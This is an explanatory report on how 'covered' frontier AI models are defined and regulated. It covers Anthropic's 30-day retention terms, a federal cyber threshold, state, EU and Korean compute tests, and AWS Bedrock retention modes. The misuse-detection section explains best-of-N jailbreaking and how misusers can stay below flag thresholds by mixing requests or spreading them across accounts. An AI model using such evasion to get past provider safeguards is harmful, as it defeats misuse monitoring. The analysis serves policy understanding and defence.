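# Covered frontier models: data retention, safety review and inference location duties, and how they are enforced

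## What is a covered model, and who decides which models are covered?

A covered model is an artificial intelligence model that a company or government has singled out for extra rules because of what the model can do or how much computing power was used to make it. The rules vary depending on who wrote them. Some require customers to let the provider store their data for a limited time. Others require the developer to publish safety documents, and some invite the developer to let government specialists test the model before release.

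Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, began designating "Covered Models" on 9 June 2026. A week earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which created a separate category of "covered frontier models". Anthropic's label is a term in a contract, while the federal one depends on a classified test of hacking ability, and a model can carry either label without the other. California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and South Korea have statutes that cover much the same models under other names.

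A prompt is whatever a person or program sends to a model, such as a question, a contract to summarise or a folder of source code. The output (or "completion") is the model's reply. Inference is running the model to turn a prompt into an output, and it happens on machines in a data centre in a particular country. Retention means keeping the prompt and output after the reply goes to the customer. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider agrees by contract to store neither once it has processed the request. "Frontier model" is a loose name for the most capable models of the day, though several laws define the term numerically.

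### Two things called safety review

People use "safety review" for two activities, one before a model's release and one after. In a pre-release review, a developer or a government tests what the model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit holes in software or help someone make a pathogen. This testing doesn't involve customer data. In a review of retained data, the provider checks real customers' stored prompts and outputs for misuse, mostly with automated classifiers (programs that flag suspect text) and sometimes with staff. A hospital's lawyer has reason to worry about the review of retained data, while a product manager with a launch date worries about the pre-release review.

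Both come with a 30-day period, which makes them easy to confuse. Anthropic's support page, *Covered Models*, gives 30 days as the minimum time the company keeps prompts and outputs from these models by default, starting when a customer sends a prompt. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the official text of the federal order, sets 30 days as the maximum time for which a developer would give the government access to a model before other trusted partners get it. That period ends before any ordinary customer has the model.

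### Who can designate a model

A provider can designate a model as covered through its contract with customers, and can change its list at any time without outside approval. A cloud platform that resells models can add its own label through its terms of service, so a model may carry the maker's label, the platform's, or both. Government officials can also assess models individually and designate them by executive decision. Alternatively, a legislature can write a test into a statute. Every model that meets the test is then covered without being individually designated, and developers have to work out for themselves whether their models meet it.

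The burden also falls on different people. Anthropic's label mainly affects customers, who lose ZDR by default, while the American state laws impose duties on developers, not customers. A reader therefore has to know whose list a model is on to understand what "covered" means.

### History: the "covered model" of SB 1047

The phrase "covered model" appeared earlier in SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million, based on average cloud prices. A modified version of such a model also counted if the further training took at least 3×10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and it never became law. One of his objections was that it selected models by size and cost, when a smaller specialised model might be just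 as dangerous.

Wiener introduced another bill, SB 53, in 2025, and it passed. The legislative tracking firm MultiState noted in *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* that the new bill, like SB 1047, reached only large developers of frontier models. SB 53 has no training-cost test and uses the term "frontier model" rather than "covered model". Articles from 2024 about what California requires of "covered models" describe duties that no developer ever had to meet.

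### Anthropic's own judgement

Under Anthropic's definition, a Covered Model is a Claude model whose capabilities are "a substantial step up from prior generations" and create elevated risk if misused. Anthropic's examples are software engineering, agentic workflows (long tasks that a model carries out with tools and little supervision), scientific reasoning and cybersecurity. The definition includes no score or named benchmark and provides no role for any outside body. Anthropic "may" designate a model that fits the definition, but does not have to.

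The list has grown in pairs:

| Designation date | Generally available | Approved partners only |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
| 31 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Mythos 5.2 |

All six belong to the tier above Claude Opus that Anthropic calls Mythos-class. The dates give a hint of how the company applies its test. Fable 5.1 joined the list less than three months after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 followed ten weeks later. Each may have been a substantial step up from the one before. Anthropic doesn't spell this out, but it seems more likely that a successor simply inherits the designation, and that "prior generations" means the Claude models before Fable and Mythos.

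Once a model is on the list, the terms apply wherever Anthropic offers it, whether in the company's own applications and developer platform or on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Other Claude models stay under the customer's existing agreement and retention settings. A temporary exception lets some eligible organisations keep zero data retention (ZDR) with the Fable models, so designation does not affect every customer in the same way.

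### Google Cloud's two lists

Google Cloud sells access to other companies' models, which it labels "Advanced AI", and to its own, which it labels "Google Frontier Models". The Advanced AI list includes all versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable and of OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. It also includes Claude Opus from version 4.7 and Claude Sonnet from version 5, but only where a customer has switched on a setting for use within Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, a scheme for vetted security work. The Google Frontier Models list has one entry, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive).

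The documentation names the covered models and the consequences of being covered, but gives no criteria for deciding which models are covered. Readers can only guess from the examples which model might be added next. Several examples suggest that cyber capability matters. The only Google model is a variant that is permissive about cyber requests, and Opus and Sonnet are covered only through the cyber programme. Agreement with the model's maker may also matter, since a customer needs the maker's approval for a ZDR exemption from the Advanced AI terms.

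Whether Opus 4.7 counts as Advanced AI under Google's terms depends on how a customer uses it. It counts when the customer runs it within the Cyber Verification Program, but not when the same customer runs it with that setting off. In either case, Opus 4.7 is not on Anthropic's list of Covered Models.

### The classified cyber benchmark

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave a group of federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, makes that determination. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant and the head of the federal agency for civilian cyber defence, but doesn't need their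 consent. Read strictly, the order lets the director choose the threshold, while another clause has developers engage "the Federal Government" to find out whether a particular model meets it. The distinction matters little in practice, because the director's threshold determines whether any given model is covered.

Under the order's wording, only cyber skill determines whether a model is covered, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but alarmingly good at biology would not qualify.

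The order defines the term only through this procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July briefing for members of Congress, listed the definition among the details the order leaves unspecified and gave 1 August 2026 as the deadline for the agencies to supply one. The order also does not call for the threshold to be published, though it provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer can therefore ask about its own model, but customers, competitors and journalists have no way to find out whether it is covered.

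Developers do not have to ask whether a model is covered. The order expressly states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance before release. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers do not take part or if the criteria are too narrow. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden advise developers to begin internal assessments of their models' cyber capabilities without waiting to be told whether the models are covered.

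### Compute and revenue tests in three American states

The state laws work from a number. Training compute is the total count of arithmetic operations that computers perform in order to train a model. It is a quantity, like miles driven, and not a speed. For a standard language model, engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02×10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold that all three states use.

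California's law, available in the law archive AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), is the template. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one that is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year is a *large* frontier developer and has heavier duties. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a small laboratory with a rich parent can't avoid those duties on the ground that its own revenue is low.

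New York and Illinois copied the thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, in nearly the same words, into the definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine writes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard". The compute threshold is older than all three laws. Another firm, McDermott, notes in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* that it matches the threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

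When a model is modified, all three laws add the compute used for any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further training that adjusts a finished model) to that of the original training run. If a company trains a model with 0.9×10²⁶ operations and later uses another 0.2×10²⁶ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1×10²⁶ and the result is a frontier model.

Suppose a company adjusts another company's large model using a modest amount of compute. The adjusted model arguably passes the compute threshold, because the original training run counts toward it. It is less clear whether the company that adjusted the model is a frontier developer. California's definition depends on the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", and this company used very little. The more natural reading excludes it, though a regulator could argue otherwise.

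The laws also differ in geographic scope. New York's applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and Illinois's disclosure requirement depends on the same kind of connection to Illinois. These limits have little practical effect. The law firm Crowell & Moring argues in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that any developer with users in one of the three states falls under that state's law, wherever the developer is based.

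### The European and Korean tests

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a category called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. It covers models with "high-impact capabilities", which a model is presumed to have once its training compute passes 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite the compute, but the Commission may reject the argument.

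The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers criteria such as the number of parameters, benchmark results and the number of users. It can change the threshold as technology changes. Revenue is not a factor in this test.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, as the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* records. It has a category of "high-performance" AI with safety duties of its own. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the threshold at a cumulative 10²⁶ operations or more, on the basis of a notice from the science ministry. The lawyer Andrew Eichen gives a narrower test: Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, lists two further conditions that a model must also meet. It has to represent the state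 of the art, and it has to have the potential for widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. (Eichen and the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* both give the figure as operations "per second", which would turn a total into a speed. Cooley's cumulative count must be the right one.)

It is hard to tell how far the Korean figure is legally binding. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, December 2025) reported that the ministry would finalise its enforcement decree largely as drafted. But Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* describes the decree of 21 January 2026 as lacking the draft's safety provisions. Eichen treats the decree and the ministry's guidelines together as interpretation that is likely to change. A developer close to the figure would be safer reading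 the Korean text with a Korean lawyer than relying on English summaries.

### One model under every trigger

In mid-November 2026, a hypothetical firm sells a general-purpose model in California and the EU. The firm had $2 billion in revenue the previous year. It trained the model, which has one trillion parameters, on 50 trillion tokens, which takes 3×10²⁶ operations by the rule of thumb. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

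| Trigger | Covered? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Covered Models | No | The label is for Claude models only |
| Google Cloud's Advanced AI | Unknown | Whether Google sells the model and chooses to list it |
| Google Frontier Models | No | The label is for Google's own models |
| Executive Order 14409 | Unknown | A classified cyber threshold |
| California | Yes | Three times the compute line, four times the revenue line |
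| New York | Probably, from 1 January 2027 | Some development, deployment or operation in the state |
| Illinois | Probably, from 1 January 2027 | A similar link for the disclosure duty; the framework duty starts in 2028 |
| European Union | Yes, by presumption | 30 times the compute line; the firm may contest it |
| South Korea | Probably not | Whether the model may affect users there, then the two extra conditions |

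California's law is easy to apply if the model really is general. If the firm had trained it only on source code and exploit reports, it might not meet the definition of a foundation model. The law would then not cover it, however many operations its training used or however well it hacked, because a model must meet all three conditions. That would be a strange outcome for a statute written with cyberattacks in mind.

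In Europe the firm has a right to argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but the argument would be weak for this model. Exceptional skill at breaking into computers is one of the main risks the category is meant to cover, and the model is so far above the threshold, at 30 times, that the firm could not plausibly dispute the measurement.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the model is covered under the federal order. Its strength at cyber tasks is relevant, but without knowing the threshold, they cannot tell whether it is strong enough. The firm could ask the government before release without triggering its publication duties in California, because SB 53 doesn't count access given primarily for evaluation as deployment. If the firm chose not to ask, the NSA might still test the model once it was on sale, since nothing in the order makes a determination conditional on the developer's request,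 but by then it would be too late for early access to serve its purpose.

New York and Illinois are "probably" only because the example has the firm selling in California. A model available over the internet will have users in New York and Illinois within hours unless the firm blocks them. The Korean act covers foreign companies whose systems may affect users in Korea, so a firm that blocks Korean customers can also reasonably argue that the act doesn't cover it.

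If better methods let the firm reach the same hacking skill with 8×10²⁵ operations, none of the three state laws would cover the model, and it would fall below the Korean threshold. It would stay above the European threshold, and its status under the executive order would not change. If the compute stayed at its original level but the firm's revenue were $400 million, the model would be just as dangerous. The firm would still be a frontier developer in California, with some reporting to do, but the heavier duties, including the published safety framework, would no longer apply.

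### Counting operations or judging capabilities

The main argument for compute thresholds is that they give certainty. A developer planning a training run can know in advance which laws it will trigger, and two people who count the operations honestly will get about the same number. California's legislators told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether developers can tell beforehand that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify it.

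Outsiders can't easily check whether a model meets the threshold, however. The transparency reports that the three states prescribe must include details such as the release date, languages and intended uses, but they don't have to include compute, and developers generally don't publish that figure. Outsiders can estimate it if they know the number of parameters and training tokens, but many companies keep those private too. A rough estimate is enough for a model at three times the threshold, but for one at 1.1 times, an outsider would need the company's records. Regulators in New York and Illinois can decide what goes into the disclosure statements that large developers must file, so they could ask for the compute figure.

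Newsom's complaint about SB 1047 still applies to its successors. Training compute measures the effort put into a model rather than the model's capabilities, which are the source of the risk. Training methods improve, so developers need fewer operations each year to produce the same capability. A small model can learn from the outputs of a large one. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem, but none of these laws counts the compute used at inference.

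A fixed threshold can also cover too many models, because more ordinary models cross it over time. Crowell & Moring cite projections that the number of models above 10²⁶ will grow from a handful now to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of those 200 will not be frontier models.

Judging capability directly avoids these problems, but someone has to do the judging, and Anthropic judges its own models. It has a reason to keep the list short, because customers who need ZDR may go elsewhere if a model is designated. Anthropic has listed its Fable and Mythos models release after release, which counts in its favour. But the definition contains no score, so nobody could show that the company had made a wrong decision.

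The NSA has no product to sell, and its secrecy has a decent argument behind it, because developers could use a published hacking benchmark to train a model to score just below the threshold. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether two similar models were treated the same way. Capability tests also can't be run until the model exists, and their results depend on how hard the testers try.

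The laws that combine the two methods do so differently. The EU covers a model if its compute is high *or* the Commission decides to include it, and the developer can argue for an exemption. This covers small dangerous models if the Commission notices them. Korea's test, as Eichen describes it, requires high compute *and* advanced capability *and* wide impact, which exempts harmless large models but also every small model, including dangerous ones. On paper, the EU's design handles both kinds of error better, though it depends on the regulator having enough staff to use its discretion.

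California first uses compute to determine which models the law covers. Each large developer must then describe its own capability thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it applies safeguards when a model crosses them. The compute step is likely to change. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment by Ziosi and colleagues, still lists which companies the law should cover among the design choices California has to make.

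## What does Anthropic keep under its Covered Model terms, and why?

Anthropic's designation affects customers more directly than the others because Anthropic stores the text they send and receive by default. If a customer writes software with Claude, that text can include much of its source code, since a coding agent reads files and includes them in its prompts.

### What happens to a stored prompt

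If an engineer at a retailer asks Claude Fable 5.2 to find a bug in a payment system, classifiers screen the request in real time, as they do for every customer. After the model replies, Anthropic keeps the request and the reply and runs automated safety systems over them to flag harmful content.

By default, no employee can read the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the support article that sets out the rule in most detail. Only a small set of approved reviewers can read it, and only through a "controlled access path", for example after an automated system flags it for potential harm. Each time a reviewer opens a conversation, the access is recorded in a log that reviewers can't alter or suppress.

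Anthropic automatically deletes the conversation after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. The article sets no time limit on either exception. Anthropic's general policy for commercial customers, *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, allows the company to keep flagged text for up to two years and its classifier scores for up to seven.

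Anthropic's documents differ on the basic retention period. The retention article gives it as 30 days, while the page that lists the Covered Models gives it as "at least 30 days" and calls this a minimum. The two are compatible if "minimum" means that a customer can't choose a shorter period. But "at least" literally sets no upper limit, so a customer who needs a firm deletion date should get one in the contract.

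Anthropic also promises not to train its models on this material without permission. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* states that the company has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission "and never will". The promise was worded differently at the June launch, when, according to the trade site CMOtech UK, Anthropic undertook not to train new Claude models on the data or use it for anything unrelated to safety. Anthropic also hoped the data would reduce false positives in its filters, which probably means testing the filters on real traffic and perhaps adjusting them to it. A customer who wants to rule out such adjustments would need to ask whether "training" includes safety classifiers as well as Claude.

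### Who lost something in June

The rule changed the position of organisations with ZDR, including companies that use it on Anthropic's developer platform, in the coding tool Claude Code under an enterprise plan, or through one of the three big cloud providers.

Zero data retention (ZDR) agreements already let Anthropic keep some data. Two days before the new rule took effect, *API and data retention*, Anthropic's documentation for developers, stated that the company would not store ZDR customers' data after returning a response, except to comply with the law or combat misuse. If its systems flagged a session, Anthropic could keep the text for up to two years. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers under these agreements. For ZDR customers, the new rule therefore mainly affects text that no classifier has flagged, which is nearly all of their text.

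On Anthropic's own platform, a ZDR customer can use Fable 5 only after an administrator switches on 30-day retention for a workspace, which is a subdivision of the customer's account, and accepts the terms that go with it. If the customer's software calls the model without retention in place, the platform refuses the request and returns an error message. The customer's other workspaces keep ZDR. The default workspace always follows the setting for the whole organisation, so the administrator has to use a different one.

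Consumer plans did not change, because Anthropic already stored conversations on those plans. If a user has agreed to let their chats be used for training, Anthropic may keep the chats in de-identified form for up to five years, so the consumer terms are looser than the Covered Model terms.

Anthropic says nothing changed for ordinary commercial accounts either. Before June, the company deleted their developer-platform traffic within 30 days, and it still does so for other models. But for Covered Models, 30 days is now the minimum rather than the maximum. Few of these customers will notice, since their data stays on the same kind of system for about the same time.

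### How the wording changed

Anthropic has rewritten the retention article since the launch. Hacker News user lebovic shared the original in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* on the day it appeared. Several promises in that version were more specific than those in force by late October.

| Subject | 9 June 2026 | Late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When staff may read content | After a flag for potential *serious* harm, or at the customer's written request | Through a controlled path, with a flag for potential harm as one example |
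| Reviewers' tools | Prevent export, copying and downloading | No statement |
| Reason to keep data past 30 days | A safety investigation, or the law | A flag from an automated system, or the law |
| Technical white paper | Linked | Not mentioned |
| ZDR with Fable models | Not available | Available to organisations that Anthropic notifies |

The first three changes were already in the late-July edition of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which still linked to the white paper. The other two came later.

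The change to the deletion exception matters most. The older phrase, "safety investigation", suggests that somebody has looked at the case and decided to pursue it, whereas a classifier can flag text without any human decision. On its face, the October wording lets Anthropic keep any conversation its software has flagged, including false alarms. The list of Covered Models still uses the older phrase, so Anthropic now publishes two versions of the same exception. Customers can't tell from the documents whether the practice changed or the new wording just describes the same practice more accurately.

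The rule on access has also loosened. In June, Anthropic listed two situations in which an employee could read a conversation, and a reader could take the list as complete. The article now says "for example", which leaves room for others. Anthropic may well still block reviewers from copying text, but the article no longer promises this. Every revision has kept the tamper-proof log and the small set of approved reviewers.

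In June, Anthropic stated in its developer documentation that it never retained conversation content "unless explicitly noted". By November, Anthropic's *API and data retention* used the softer wording "not retained by default", with Covered Models as the exception. Neither statement fits well with Anthropic's general commercial policy of storing ordinary developer traffic for up to 30 days.

The white paper, which Anthropic put in its Trust Center (a website for security documents), covered the privacy controls and the threats the company had in mind for the retained data. The research firm Forrester told clients in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) that the paper also explained when Anthropic keeps data beyond the 30 days. That explanation would settle much of the doubt about the deletion exception, so it is odd that the main article no longer directs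 customers to the paper.

### Misuse spread across many requests

Anthropic says it needs to retain data because some attacks can't be detected from any single request. Its simplest example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. If a filter stops 99% of the variations and each attempt is independent, 200 attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success. The filter may classify the successful prompt as harmless, but the failed attempts just before it are strong evidence of an attack.

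Other misuse involves steps that each look like normal work. An intruder might ask for a network scanner in one session and help with a login script in another, using a different account. Anthropic cites state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as campaigns that its classifiers can detect only by comparing many requests. It also reports thefts of enterprise customers' credentials. Requests made with a stolen key look like the customer's own until someone compares them with the customer's usual traffic.

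A worked example shows how much this kind of comparison can help. The numbers are invented and do not describe Anthropic's classifiers. Suppose that a classifier flags 2% of harmless requests and 10% of harmful ones, and that each flag is independent of the others. This is a poor classifier, since it misses nine harmful requests in ten. Now let each account send 200 requests, all harmless or all harmful. The chance that an account collects at least 10 flags is

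P(at least 10 flags) = 1 − Σ C(200, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to 9,

where p is the chance of a flag on one request and C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of 200. A harmless account averages 4 flags and has a 0.75% chance of reaching 10. A misuser averages 20 and has a 99.6% chance. A classifier that is nearly useless on one request separates the two groups well over 200.

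The rarity of misuse changes this assessment. If one account in 10,000 is malicious, a million accounts include 100 malicious ones.

| Flags needed to trigger a review | Misusers caught, out of 100 | Harmless accounts caught, out of 999,900 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | about 982,000 |
| 10 | almost 100 | about 7,500 |
| 15 | 91 | about 15 |

At a threshold of 10 flags, about 75 harmless accounts are caught for every misuser. If Anthropic suspended all of them automatically, nearly 99% of the suspensions would be mistakes. Someone therefore has to review the flagged accounts before anyone acts on them, and reviewers need saved content to read.

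Raising the threshold to 15 seems to remove the problem while missing only nine misusers. That result assumes that flags fall at random on harmless accounts, which they don't. A firm that tests its clients' security constantly sends requests that look like an attacker's. If 1,000 of the million accounts belong to such firms and the classifier flags 10% of their requests, as it does for misusers, about 900 of them pass the threshold of 15, along with 91 misusers. No threshold can separate the two groups because their flags have the same distribution, so telling them apart requires the content of the requests or knowledge of who the customer is.

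Misusers can also adapt to stay below 10 flags. One who hides 20 harmful requests among 180 harmless ones has about a 5% chance of reaching 10. One who spreads 200 harmful requests evenly over ten accounts is almost certain to stay below 10 on every account, although the ten together would be easy to spot. This supports Anthropic's claim that it needs to compare accounts with each other as well as requests within one account, provided it can tell which accounts belong together.

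### Does this require keeping the text?

A provider could do the counting in this example without storing prompts, by checking each request, deleting the text and keeping only a running total of flags for each account. Anthropic already keeps classifier results for ZDR customers, and it could already keep the text of a flagged session. The statistical argument is therefore a good reason to keep scores, but it doesn't justify storing everyone's unflagged conversations.

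The argument for storing the text rests on cases where the classifier's score is missing or misleading. When an attacker splits a job into innocent-looking pieces, the classifier may flag none of them, leaving no flags to count. When Anthropic learns of a new jailbreak, it can search the past month of stored text for other people who used it, whereas the old scores come from a classifier that wasn't designed to detect it. A reviewer trying to tell a security firm from an attacker will also want to read the text around the flagged request. These advantages are harder to quantify than the effect of counting flags.

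Anthropic's reasons also don't explain why the period is 30 days. A slow attacker can spread a campaign over three months, while a burst of best-of-N attempts may be over within an hour. Anthropic most likely chose 30 days for convenience, since that was already the standard period for commercial traffic on the developer platform.

### The missing evidence

Anthropic writes that it has seen "substantial evidence of attempted misuse of AI models" in recent months, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some of them by agents acting on their own. This shows that a threat exists, but not that storing text for 30 days helped to stop any misuse. Anthropic credits no particular case to the retained data, and there appears to be no published example of a misuser it caught because of the June rule and would otherwise have missed. There are also no public figures for how many conversations Anthropic's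 systems flag, how many of those a person reads, or how many turn out to be harmful.

Anthropic also hoped that retaining data would reduce false positives. In its launch announcement of 1 September, *Made with Fable 5.1*, it reported that its newest cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests than before. Retained traffic may have contributed, but Anthropic attributes the improvement partly to a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, and it doesn't mention the stored data as a cause.

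Anthropic has good reasons to keep some of this private, because a detailed account of how it caught an attacker would help the next attacker. Yearly totals of flags, human reviews and confirmed cases would reveal much less, and they would let customers judge whether they are getting anything in return for losing ZDR.

### Objections and Anthropic's replies

Many customers had negotiated ZDR before they agreed to use Claude. Forrester told its clients that using a Mythos-class model voids such an agreement for that traffic, with no opt-out, and Quartz (2026) also reported that the rule overrides earlier arrangements. Anthropic answers that the rule applies only to specific models, so customers keep ZDR on every other Claude model and in every workspace where they haven't turned retention on. That is a fair reply to a charge of broken promises, because no existing traffic lost its protection,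 and on Anthropic's platform an administrator has to accept the new terms first.

It is a weaker reply to the practical complaint that a company unable to accept retention had to do without the best models while its competitors used them. The trade publication CX Today reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted internal use of the models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt them. Forrester also warned that any software supplier can switch to a Mythos-class model overnight. A firm that has kept ZDR in its own account may then find that a supplier is sending its data to a model subject to retention.

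Anthropic relaxed its position within three months, when it announced the temporary ZDR exception for the Fable models. The exception covers eligible customers' internal business applications until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's system for monitoring data that customers store themselves, is ready. This makes it hard to argue that retention is essential for every customer. A bank's internal tools are probably low risk, since strangers can't sign up for them. But a thief would want stolen credentials for just this sort of account, and Anthropic cited such thefts as one reason for monitoring traffic over time.

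Customers also worry about the security of the retained data. A month of prompts from thousands of companies contains source code, contracts and unreleased plans, whereas under ZDR there was almost nothing of the kind to steal and little for a court to demand. Anthropic points to its security programme, its access log and its duty to notify customers of a breach. Eligible organisations can also manage their own encryption keys and receive audit logs of access to their data. The access log and the limit on reviewers are sensible protection against a curious employee, but they would do less against an outside attacker who had broken into the storage. Retention also burdens customers when nothing is stolen, because a company that adds another trusted data vendor has to notify its own customers and update its contracts, as Anthropic acknowledges.

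Forrester raised a related concern about government access, noting that the 30-day window "lines up with" the one in the White House order on frontier models. But the government's window closes before customers have the model, so the government could more plausibly get the data through the legal exception to deletion. That exception applies to anything a company stores, regardless of why or for how long.

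Anthropic says it keeps data beyond 30 days only in "rare cases", and its general policy lets it keep flagged text for up to two years. How rare those cases are depends on how often the classifiers flag text. At the invented rate of 2%, a customer who sent 200 harmless requests would have four flagged on average, and under the October wording Anthropic could keep all four long after deleting the rest. Its real rate may be far lower, or it may clear false alarms quickly and delete the text on time. But the terms don't require it to clear them quickly, and they give the customer no right to be told that Anthropic has kept a conversation.

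## How do the cloud platforms apply the retention rule?

Many organisations get Claude through a cloud company instead of directly from Anthropic. The main services are Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry, which sell models from several developers alongside other computing services. Anthropic can't change settings in another company's cloud, so each platform has to enforce the retention rule for Covered Models itself, with a technical check that blocks requests from customers who haven't agreed to the rule.

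### Bedrock's retention modes

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company, controls retention on Bedrock through a setting called a mode. AWS's *Data retention* lists four, from least to most permissive:

| Mode | What the customer permits |
|---|---|
| `none` | AWS stores nothing, and the model's developer receives nothing |
| `default` | AWS may store text for abuse checks if the model's own policy provides for it |
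| `aws_review` | AWS may store text, and its staff may read it |
| `provider_data_share` | Originally, AWS could also pass the text to the developer; AWS now calls the mode "legacy" and shares nothing under it |

A customer can choose a mode for a whole account or for a project, which is a subdivision of an account. A fifth value, `inherit`, means that nobody has chosen a mode at that level, and new accounts and projects start with it. AWS finds the mode for a request with this rule:

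effective mode = first value other than `inherit` in (project → account → model default)

AWS also publishes a list of allowed modes for each model. The list contains only `aws_review` and `provider_data_share` for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, but all four modes for Claude Opus 4.8. A request goes through if its effective mode is at least as permissive as the least permissive mode on the model's list.

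AWS keeps nothing from Opus 4.8, whatever mode the customer has permitted, because the list for that model includes `none`. Bedrock customers consent to a mode rather than to a particular model, so an account that chose `aws_review` to use Fable 5 already meets the retention condition for Fable 5.2 and will meet it for any later model that needs the same mode.

### A bank with one exception

Suppose a bank sets its account to `none`, sets one research project to `aws_review`, and leaves its other projects on `inherit`. Bedrock has two endpoints (web addresses to which software sends requests), bedrock-runtime and bedrock-mantle, and only bedrock-mantle supports projects.

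| Request | Effective mode | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 through bedrock-runtime | `none`, from the account | AWS returns an error |
| Fable 5.2 in an ordinary project | `none`, from the account | AWS lists the model as unavailable |
| Fable 5.2 in the research project | `aws_review`, from the project | The model replies, and AWS keeps the text for up to 30 days |
| Opus 4.8 in the research project | `aws_review`, from the project | The model replies, and AWS keeps nothing |

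The research project has to use bedrock-mantle, which may be inconvenient. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, the data sheet for the original Fable model, recommends bedrock-runtime for new applications and lists the model on bedrock-mantle only in Northern Virginia. If the bank needs bedrock-runtime, it has to permit review for the whole account in that region or open a second account for Fable. Permitting account-wide review wouldn't expose the bank's Opus 4.8 traffic, but it would remove the retention block on Fable for every team in the account.

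### Forbidding retention centrally

A project's mode takes priority over the account's, so anyone who can edit a project can override an account set to `none`. To prevent this, a company can use a service control policy, a rule that applies to all the AWS accounts in an organisation. AWS publishes an example that blocks anyone from changing an account's retention mode, or creating or updating a project, unless the chosen mode is `none`. Another version blocks only the two modes that permit human review, for companies that accept automated checks but don't want AWS staff reading their text. Both versions keep the Fable models switched off.

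The second example covers the commands for bedrock-mantle but not the equivalent command in Bedrock's main control interface, so an employee could still turn on `aws_review` for the account there. The first example covers both.

Under AWS's own rules, the stricter policy doesn't prevent retention by itself, although AWS writes that it ensures "no inference data is ever retained". The policy only blocks changes to the retention setting, so accounts in a region nobody has configured stay on `inherit` and the model's default applies. Fable remains blocked there, but AWS may still keep text from other models whose defaults allow it. To rule out retention, a customer also has to set `none` in every region it uses.

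For the same reason, the policy doesn't undo an earlier opt-in. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, a June news report, advised that teams that had already opted in should deploy the policy to restore zero retention. These teams would also have to change the existing setting back.

Companies had no chance to put these controls in place before the launch. According to *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock*, a 10 June critique by the security firm Securosis, AWS published instructions for turning on data sharing before it published the policy for blocking it. Securosis also warned that bedrock-mantle events appear under a separate name in AWS's logs, so a security team whose alerts covered only regular Bedrock events could miss an employee opting in.

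### From sharing with Anthropic to review by AWS

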